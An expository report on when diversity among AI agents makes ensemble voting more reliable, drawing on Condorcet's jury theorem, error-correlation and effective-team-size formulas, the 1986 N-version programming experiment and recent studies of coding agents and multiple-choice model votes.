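# When diversity among AI agents makes an ensemble more reliable, and when it does nothing

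## What an ensemble of agents is and how its failures are counted

An ensemble of AI agents is a group of agents that work on the same task, together with a procedure that turns their outputs into one result. Developers use ensembles to answer questions, check documents and code, and grade the work of other AI systems. The practice rests on the intuition that a conclusion is more reliable when several reviewers reach it without consulting one another than when only one reviewer has looked.

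How much safer depends on whether the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for people who oversee AI deployments, warns that agents built on similar models share blind spots, and that when they all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like corroboration. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect by giving nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asking whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. A single model was right about 68% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, these unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time, but they were right only 90.9% of the time. They were still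 more reliable than a single model's verdicts, no doubt partly because models agree more often on easy items.

### Agents, teams and combining rules

In this report, an agent is a model together with its prompt, its tools and the information it receives, so two different agents can run on the same model. A uniform team consists of copies of one agent, while the members of a mixed team differ in model, prompt, evidence or role.

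The combining rule is the procedure that turns the members' outputs into the final result. It is usually a vote for questions with a fixed set of answers and an average for numbers. When the outputs are essays or programs, a judge (often another model) may pick one, or a further model may read them all and write a blend. The rule determines how much of the members' knowledge reaches the final result. Oracle accuracy is the share of inputs on which at least one member is right, which is the accuracy that a judge who always picked a right answer when there was one would achieve. The all-wrong rate is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong, and no rule that only selects among the members' answers can have a lower error rate than that.

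Designers can make an ensemble's members differ in several ways. The simplest is random sampling. A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers. A designer can also reword the prompt, assign a persona, use a model from another maker, supply different tools or documents, or assign roles, such as having one agent draft and another look for mistakes. What the members still have in common depends on the method. Copies that differ only by sampling share every fact and habit the model learned in training, while agents that run on different models but read the same document are all exposed to any errors in it.

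### Which differences count

Two outputs can look different and still be equivalent for the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) defines functional diversity as a difference that a user would perceive as meaningful, and specifies what counts for each of eight kinds of task. For a question with one correct answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest, no difference between responses counts. For a request to name any Spanish-speaking country, a different correct answer counts. For a mathematics problem, the difference that counts is a different solution strategy, for a request for advice a different view, and for creative writing a different plot, tone or genre.

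Variety of wording is a poor measure of any of this. Jain and colleagues had 22 people label pairs of responses as the same or different, then compared the labels with automatic measures. Difference in vocabulary correlated with the human labels at only 0.25 on questions with one answer, compared with 0.70 on creative writing, though each figure is based on just fifteen pairs.

The taxonomy covers repeated output from a single model and judges diversity by its value to a reader. An ensemble combines outputs by a rule before the reader sees the result, so the definition has to change again. Suppose two agents have to find how many divisors 196 has. One lists them and misses one, while the other factorises the number and makes an arithmetic error. Both report eight, but the correct answer is nine. A student might learn something from comparing the two methods, and the taxonomy would class them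 as diverse, but a vote would count two identical wrong answers. If the user had asked for a riddle instead, two different texts would have been what they wanted. For an ensemble, therefore, functional diversity means difference in what the agents do on the task, above all in which inputs they get wrong.

### Condorcet's theorem and three small teams

The Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority decisions mathematically in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement of his result. It applies to a group that decides by majority between two possible answers, one of them correct. If every member has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether the others are, then the probability of a correct majority increases with group size (counting odd sizes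 only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted towards the correct answer, and more tosses make it likelier that the correct answer comes up more than half the time.

If three independent members are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such members, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%.

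If the three members are each still right 80% of the time but always err together, every vote is unanimous and the majority is also right 80% of the time.

Independence does not guarantee a gain either. If three independent members have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the two weaker members wrongly outvote the strongest on 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.1% of questions and correct its mistakes on only 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9%. The majority vote is therefore right on 86.8% of questions, below the 90% that the best member achieves alone.

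Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show in *Are Two Better than One?* that adding two members makes a group's majority vote more accurate if the weights that an optimal vote would give them sum to more than the weight of any existing member. For independent members, that weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right. A 90% member has odds of 9 to 1, and two 75% members have odds of 3 to 1 each, so their combined weight equals that of the stronger member, and the majority of the three is right exactly 90% of the time. Adding two 70% members instead would lower the accuracy below 90%, while adding two 80% members would raise it to 92.8%. As Feld and Grofman observe in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, a group can be more accurate than a single member even when every added member is less accurate than the first.

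### Correlated errors

Agents' errors can coincide even when the agents don't communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that link the votes of people who never speak to each other, including shared evidence, concepts, methods and surroundings. Language models also share much of their training text and many training procedures.

The standard measure is the pairwise error correlation, ρ. Each agent gets a 1 for every question it answers wrong and a 0 for every question it answers right, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' scores, averaged over all pairs in the team. If two agents each miss 20% of questions and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same question 4% of the time. If they both miss the same question 12% of the time, the excess is 8 percentage points. The largest possible excess is 16 points, which occurs when they miss exactly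 the same questions, so ρ = 8/16 = 0.5.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model for cases between independence and complete overlap. With probability ρ, all members share a single outcome, right or wrong, and otherwise they are independent. The majority is then right with probability ρp + (1 − ρ)R, where R is the accuracy of an independent majority. The table compares a team with ρ = 0.5 to the teams already worked through. All figures are for two-answer questions.

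| Team of three | Majority vote right | At least one member right | Right when all agree | Gain over best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/80/80, independent | 89.6% | 99.2% | 98.5% | +9.6 points |
| 80/80/80, ρ = 0.5 | 84.8% | 89.6% | 86.3% | +4.8 points |
| 80/80/80, always err together | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 90/70/70, independent | 86.8% | 99.1% | 98.0% | −3.2 points |

Agreement quickly becomes less reliable as correlation rises. When three independent members agree, they are wrong in about one case in 65, but at ρ = 0.5 they are wrong in about one in seven.

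Condorcet's conclusions survive mild correlation. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that both parts of the theorem hold if the average correlation between votes stays below a certain bound. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) summarises the result as showing that larger juries can tolerate less correlation. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends the large-group part to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. A pool of models does not meet that condition if the correlation between their errors stays the same as more models join. For instance, in the shared-outcome model with p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.8, accuracy levels off at 84% as the team grows.

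Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, treat repeated runs of one model as independent once the question is fixed. Across questions, the runs' results are correlated because some questions are harder for the model than others. If p_k is the model's chance of success on question k and p̄ is the average of those chances, the correlation ρ is the variance of p_k across questions divided by p̄(1 − p̄). A model with an 80% chance on every question has ρ = 0, and voting over repeated runs improves it as Condorcet's theorem predicts. A model that always solves 80% of the questions and always fails the rest has the same average accuracy, but its ρ is 1 and voting does not improve it. For two-answer questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič also derive a limit on how much voting can raise or lower the accuracy of a large team of copies. The limit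 is 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ), or 6.4 percentage points when p̄ and ρ are both 0.8.

### Effective team size

A popular way of expressing ρ is to convert it into a number of independent members. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the short derivation. Score each member 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and take the team's mean score. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance ρp(1 − p). There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances (each pair counts twice), so the mean has variance

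p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

A team of M independent members would have variance p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

As N grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.8, the limit is 1.25, and thirty agents count as 30/24.2, or about 1.24. The formula is exact when all members have equal accuracy and every pair has the same correlation; otherwise it is an approximation. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

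Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives an effective size of 2.18. The first five accounted for about 90% of that. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By subtraction, they gave the same wrong label on 29 of those items and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22, so about two fifths of the 51 failures showed up as disagreement.

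Most of Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones do not look more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, correlated at 0.56, giving the three an effective size of 1.41. Across the six frontier models in the study, pairs from different companies correlated at 0.42 and pairs of Google's Gemini models at 0.40, so using models from different companies did practically nothing to reduce the correlation. Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight model lowered it to 0.07. That is a real functional difference, but the paired models also differ greatly in skill.

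Effective team size describes the variance of an average, but the accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often more than half the ballots are wrong, so effective size alone doesn't determine how well the vote does. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows this with the shared-outcome model, in which the vote keeps gaining from the cases where members are independent even after effective size has flattened out. In measurements by Hossain and colleagues, three frontier judges with an effective size of 1.41 reached 93.3% by majority vote. Adding the three Gemini models and five small open-weight models raised the effective size to 3.83 but lowered the vote to 91.5%, because the added judges were weaker.

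ρ also does not determine how a vote will turn out. Kaniovski stresses that accuracies and pairwise correlations leave the full pattern of votes open. Suppose three members are each right 80% of the time and their pairwise correlations are all zero. If all three are right on 48% of questions, two are right on another 48%, and none is right on the remaining 4%, the majority is right 96% of the time. If instead all three are right on 52%, two on 36%, and one on 12%, the majority is right only 88% of the time, although at least one member is always right. The members make the same number of errors in both cases, but the majority is wrong less often when all three err together on a few questions than when two err together on more questions. Hossain and colleagues observed a related effect in judges: when mistakes were concentrated in a subgroup, measured correlation could fall while majority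 decisions became less reliable.

### Choosing the baseline

Whether an ensemble helps also depends on what it is compared with. The team at 90/70/70 has an average accuracy of 76.7%, so its majority vote is ten points more accurate than its average member and three points less accurate than its best. A report that gives only the first comparison will mislead anyone who could have used the 90% agent alone.

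Kohli's data show the same split. On the sentence-pair task the panel scored 72.0%, compared with an average of 67.5% for its nine models and 71.8% for the best one. On two further datasets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli argues that earlier work favoured panels because it compared them with the average judge. Comparing them with the best model is stricter, but a user without labelled examples would not have known which model to pick, since Qwen3-32B was best on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. For that user, the average model's score is a fair guide to how well a single model would have done.

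A third baseline is a single agent given as much computation as the whole team. A team of five uses roughly five times the computation of one agent, and a single agent could use that computation for longer reasoning. Few studies make this comparison. Fortuna and Bertalanič made it with small open-weight models that had to answer grade-school mathematics problems before explaining their answers. When agents saw one another's responses and revised their answers over two further rounds, accuracy rose by 26.5 points with one peer and by 26.6 points with 29. A single agent with five times the token budget gained 12.4 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore attribute a substantial part of the gain from revision to the chance to reason before committing to an answer, which an agent can have without a team.

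## Programs written independently that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers encountered correlated failure long before anyone combined language models. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams independently write a program from the same specification. A computer then runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. Engineers already triplicated hardware components for similar protection. Hardware fails largely because it wears out, and separate components wear out at different times. But a program fails because of a design mistake, and it will generally fail again on the same input, so extra versions help only where their programmers made different mistakes.

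If versions of a program fail independently, two that each fail on one input in 10,000 would fail together on only one in 100 million. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself when their outputs differed by too much. Some proponents argued that developers could accept less reliable versions and rely on voting to make up the difference. Others wanted to test versions by checking whether their outputs agreed, so that testers wouldn't have to work out the correct ones.

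### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar points, evaluates fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no outputs.

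Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

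Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent. They got about 126 times in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was 100.5 standard deviations higher, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

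About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Another shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second version failed, so did the first.

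Knight and Leveson suspected that the programs failed on the same inputs because some parts of a problem are harder than others for nearly everyone. When they asked the programmers which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Contact between the programmers does not explain the shared failures, since in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved versions from both universities, which are on opposite sides of the United States. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

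### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, with too little testing and no proper development method. They pointed to a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. Those teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and found only one identical pair among them.

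In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also rejected the count of identical faults as evidence, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause failure on the same input, and the UCLA study did not report whether failures coincided. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, so the versions could differ less in design than their six languages suggest. The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's position came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which failures were again dependent. Its development method was close to the one used at UCLA, and one of the critics took part in the analysis.

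The data nevertheless support the critics' view that voting improves reliability. Knight and Leveson reported that their average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million and the average vote of three on about 40. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting therefore removed most of the failures, but a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of about forty. Six of the versions never failed in the million tests, so no vote could have beaten the best version. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) likewise conclude that multiple versions clearly bring some gain but that researchers disagree about how much.

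The error from assuming independence matters most where reliability requirements are strictest. Aviation regulators ask for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at that level.

### Why separate authors fail together

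Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how such coincidences arise even when the programmers have no contact with each other. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose version would fail on x. A version drawn at random therefore fails on x with probability θ(x), which measures how hard the input is. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs, is p, the expected failure rate of a version drawn at random.

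Now draw two versions independently. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ². By the definition of variance, the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

The first term is how often two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. Since a variance is never negative, two versions drawn in this way fail together at least that often. Unless every input is equally hard, they fail together more often, even though the programmers work independently.

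Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, that half of all versions fail on each hard input, and that no version fails on the rest. The mean failure rate, p, is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen versions would both fail on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs. In this example, they both fail on 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, ten times as many. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the failure rate across inputs. Dividing it by p(1 − p), as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula for repeated runs of one model, gives an error correlation of 0.47.

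A majority vote of three versions does not make this population more reliable. On an easy input all three versions are right. On a hard one each version has a 50% chance of failing, and so does the majority, so the system fails on 5% of inputs, the same as a single version. If the versions failed independently at that rate, the vote would fail on only 0.7%. If 60% of versions failed on each hard input, a vote of three would fail on 64.8% of the hard inputs, and a larger vote would fail on more. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting cannot raise the average failure rate as long as θ(x), the proportion of versions that fail on input x, never exceeds one half. When θ(x) is below one half for some inputs and above it for others, adding versions reduces failures on the easier inputs but increases them on the harder ones. In one of their numerical cases, the best number of versions was seven.

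They also worked through a case they considered closer to practice. About 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of versions to fail, for an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Five versions reduce the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Reaching one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, while the formula predicts five.

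The result is an average over possible draws, so two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs even if their population has a high variance. A designer can't identify such pairs from the theory and would have to find them by testing.

### Methods that make different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw all versions from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers produce by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, say θ_A and θ_B, with averages p_A and p_B. A version made by method A and a version made by method B then both fail on input x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives

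P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, it can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose again that each method in the example has a hard tenth of inputs on which half of its versions fail, but that the two hard tenths don't overlap. Each version still fails on 5% of inputs, but no input causes versions from both methods to fail. The covariance is −0.0025, which exactly cancels the 0.25% joint failure rate expected under independence. If the hard tenths overlap only by chance, so that 1% of inputs are hard for both methods, the covariance is zero and the joint failure rate is 0.25%.

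| Source of the versions | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| One method | 2.5% | 5% |
| A different method for each, hard inputs overlapping by chance | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| A different method for each, no overlap | 0% | 0% |

All the versions in the table are equally reliable on their own. If only two methods are available, a system of three versions has to use one method twice. On the inputs that are hard for the repeated method, both of its versions fail together a quarter of the time and outvote the third, so the system fails on 2.5% of inputs. That is half the failure rate of a single version, but more than three times the rate if all three versions failed independently. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for how best to allocate methods in systems that need two of three versions to be right, except under assumptions that nobody can check in practice.

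In this model, the value of combining two particular methods depends on whether the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Knight and Leveson drew a similar practical lesson from hardware designers, who look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them rather than relying on chance to make designs differ.

### Language models as the programmers

N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems, because writing N versions costs roughly N times as much as writing one. Language models can now write versions cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with producing many of them. A developer can also change the model, the prompt or the programming language while holding the rest fixed, which was never practical with human teams.

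*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment from its original specification, with coding agents as the programmers. A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it write and run code. The study used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in five such systems, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

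Of these 48 versions, 27 never failed. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, when only 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Among the Python versions alone, coincident failures occurred on 419 of these inputs, and the counts for Rust and for Pascal were also 419, so changing the programming language made almost no difference to which inputs caused them.

Most of the shared failures come from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be much larger than the circle whose diameter is the longest side, which also contains all three points. The programs therefore reported that points did not fit when they did. A smaller group of failures resembles the cosine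 mistake of 1986. Some versions compared an angle's complement with a threshold, while the reference program compared the angle itself, and the two comparisons gave different results at limited precision. Ron and colleagues attribute these failures to an ambiguity in the specification.

Changing the agent helped somewhat more than changing the language. Among pairs of versions that both failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same software system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems. But 50 of those 158 pairs showed no positive correlation, so some pairs were complementary. None of the eleven admitted versions from OpenAI's Codex failed, so the circle fault was common but not universal.

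Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible teams of three. The average team failed on 131 inputs and the average single version on 387, which they regard as the best evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Much of that difference is due to one bad version that failed on 10,469 inputs; the other 47 averaged 173. Voting reliably suppresses an outlier of that kind, and no team failed on more than 419 inputs, but it cannot suppress the circle fault when two of the three members have it. Of the teams, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single versions, so a developer who picks at random gains something from using a team, though one who could identify any of the 27 versions that never failed would not.

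A single specification with one dominant trap cannot show how typical such shared failures are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used twelve models, five languages and three prompts to generate programs for 224 programming-contest problems. One prompt gave only the task, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. The models were mostly smaller than those in the agent study and did not include the very largest. The study dropped programs that failed any of three basic tests, as in the 1986 screening, and ran the rest on about thirty tests per problem.

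Nogueira and colleagues measured how much a majority vote raised the chance of passing every test, compared with the team's average member. Across all teams, the gain was 43% (three versions) and 44% (five versions) of what it would have been if the versions had failed independently. The table separates teams whose versions share a model, language or prompt from teams whose versions differ in that respect.

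| Factor | Three versions, same | Three versions, varied | Five versions, same | Five versions, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model mattered most, changing the language had a modest effect, and changing the prompt had very little. Asking for an unconventional solution barely altered the structure of the code, let alone the inputs on which it failed. These percentages measure how well the versions complement one another, not how good the result is. Five versions from one model passed every test 94% of the time, compared with 91% for five from different models, because strong models got more programs through the screening and so supplied more of the single-model teams.

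Some pairs of models complemented each other much better than others. Teams built from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five versions. Even their failures coincided more often than they would by chance, so on average no pair of models reached the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows. No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, passed every test 97% of the time, and GPT-OSS alone did so 98% of the time.

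The independence baseline in these figures treats all tests of a problem as equally hard. If some are harder than others, then by Eckhardt and Lee's argument, even models with no habits in common will show correlated failures. Nogueira and colleagues partly allowed for this by analysing boundary cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, separately from ordinary ones. Correlation was high in both groups and higher for the boundary cases. An analysis would have to adjust for the difficulty of each test to fully separate the effect of shared habits from that of hard inputs.

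They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Voting could still benefit from the different patterns, because each input gets its own vote, but it would lose that benefit if the system later received mostly inputs on which the common flaw makes every program fail. On another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they used a slow method, and 209 of them came from just four models. The strongest models never made that mistake. Adding one of them to a team would change which inputs its members get wrong, but that model could also handle the inputs that the slow programs fail on without the rest of the team.

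## Majority votes among thirty language models on multiple-choice tests

In the programming experiments, no mix of models was more reliable than the best single model. Researchers can check whether the same is true of multiple-choice tests on a much larger scale, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered the same thousands of questions. The records also show which wrong answer each model gave. This matters because two models in a team of three outvote a correct third if they choose the same wrong option, but produce a three-way tie if they choose different ones.

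### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. They used data from two leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. On Helm, the models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

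Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong options tempt anyone who half understands the question, so part of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. But agreement also varied with the models' characteristics. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 2.2 points higher when they had the same developer. The accuracy effect was smaller on the Hugging Face leaderboard, at about 5 points. A designer who picks the strongest model from each of three companies therefore avoids the shared errors associated with having the same developer, but not those associated with high accuracy.

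Agreement on wrong answers leaves out how often two models err together in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that covers both. It has to allow for accuracy, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy are so on only 50%. Their measure, called CAPA, is

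κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the probability that two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as these two and their errors fell evenly on the wrong options. For two 80% accurate models and four options, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3%. If the models agree 80% of the time, κ = (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A κ of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes on this measure too.

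Similarity also affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' free-text answers were correct. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects real differences in quality, but after controlling for accuracy the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

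Kim and colleagues describe how this happens when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge marks a wrong answer as right if it made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if it missed the question itself. In their data, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

### Thirty models and 31,900 teams

When models make similar errors, a vote can correct fewer of them, but it may still improve accuracy. Donghwan Kim tested whether it does in a preprint, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026). He gave thirty models 500 randomly drawn MMLU-Pro questions. Their accuracy ranged from 49% (GPT-4o-mini) to 85% (Qwen3.6-plus), and they included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. The main analysis uses the 356 questions for which his program could extract an answer from all thirty models' responses. He then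 formed every possible team of two, three or four models, 31,900 in all, and counted a vote as right when more than half of the members were right.

In every team, some other member was right on at least one question that the best member got wrong. Yet the vote beat the best member in just 9.98% of the 4,060 teams of three. Across all team sizes the share was 1.27%, but the voting rule accounts for much of that low figure. A team of two is right only when both members are, so it can never beat its better member, and a two-two split in a team of four counts as wrong. When the rule was changed so that the most popular answer won, 4.52% of the teams of four beat their best member.

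A vote of three differs from its best member only where the other two both correct it or, as often happened in the earlier team with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, both wrongly outvote it, so

gain over the best member = P(best wrong, both others right) − P(best right, both others wrong).

Potential for improvement exists as soon as one other member is right where the best is wrong, but the vote needs both.

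Kim included every combination of three models, so many of the 4,060 teams pair a strong model with two much weaker ones. The 9.98% is therefore the success rate of a team drawn at random from the thirty models. The rate could be quite different among closely matched models, which a designer would be more likely to combine.

The comparison also favours the best member, because Kim used the same questions to pick that member and to compare it with the vote, and a model can score highest partly by luck. When he picked the best member on half of the questions and made the comparison on the other half, the share of three-model teams whose vote beat it rose, but only to 18.71%, averaged over twenty random splits. Some of that increase may be noise, since each comparison used only 178 questions.

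Voting did not help more teams when Kim included harder questions. The 356 questions were easier than the ones he dropped, with an average accuracy of 79% compared with 66%. When he scored each team on all the questions for which its own members gave readable answers, typically 461, the share of teams that beat their best member fell slightly, to 8.05%. On a second test, TruthfulQA, the share across all team sizes was 1.09%, close to the 1.27% on MMLU-Pro.

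### How a diversity score can measure weakness

If most teams fail, designers will want to predict which ones will succeed, and researchers have proposed many diversity scores for this purpose. Most of these scores start from a table of how often two models are right or wrong together. The table's entries, a, b, c and d, are shares of all questions and sum to one.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
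|---|---|---|
| Model A right | a | b |
| Model A wrong | c | d |

Disagreement is b + c, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. Double fault is d, the share that both get wrong. Kim adds a score he calls strict diversity, b + c + d, the share that at least one gets wrong. For larger teams, he averages each score over all pairs.

These scores are tied to accuracy by simple arithmetic. Model A is wrong on c + d of the questions and model B on b + d. The average of the two error rates is therefore

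1 − mean accuracy = d + (b + c)/2 = double fault + half of disagreement.

Weak models make more errors, which are split between the two terms, so they tend to score higher on both. The table shows two hypothetical pairs of models answering 100 questions.

| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
| Both right | 85 | 50 |
| Exactly one right (disagreement) | 10 | 20 |
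| Both wrong (double fault) | 5 | 30 |
| Strict diversity | 15 | 50 |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The weak pair's errors are more correlated, and its models are both wrong on the same 30 questions, compared with 5 for the other pair. But the weak pair has twice the disagreement and more than three times the strict diversity, so a designer who relied on either score would choose it.

In Kim's data, strict diversity almost entirely reflected how inaccurate a team's members were. For teams of three, its rank correlation with one minus mean accuracy was 0.991, so ranking teams from most to least diverse gave nearly the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest mean accuracy. Kim attributes this to how strongly the models' errors overlap; the arithmetic alone does not require it. The accuracies of the best and average member together accounted for 98.9% of the variation in teams'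 ranking by strict diversity, 92.2% by disagreement and 85.7% by double fault.

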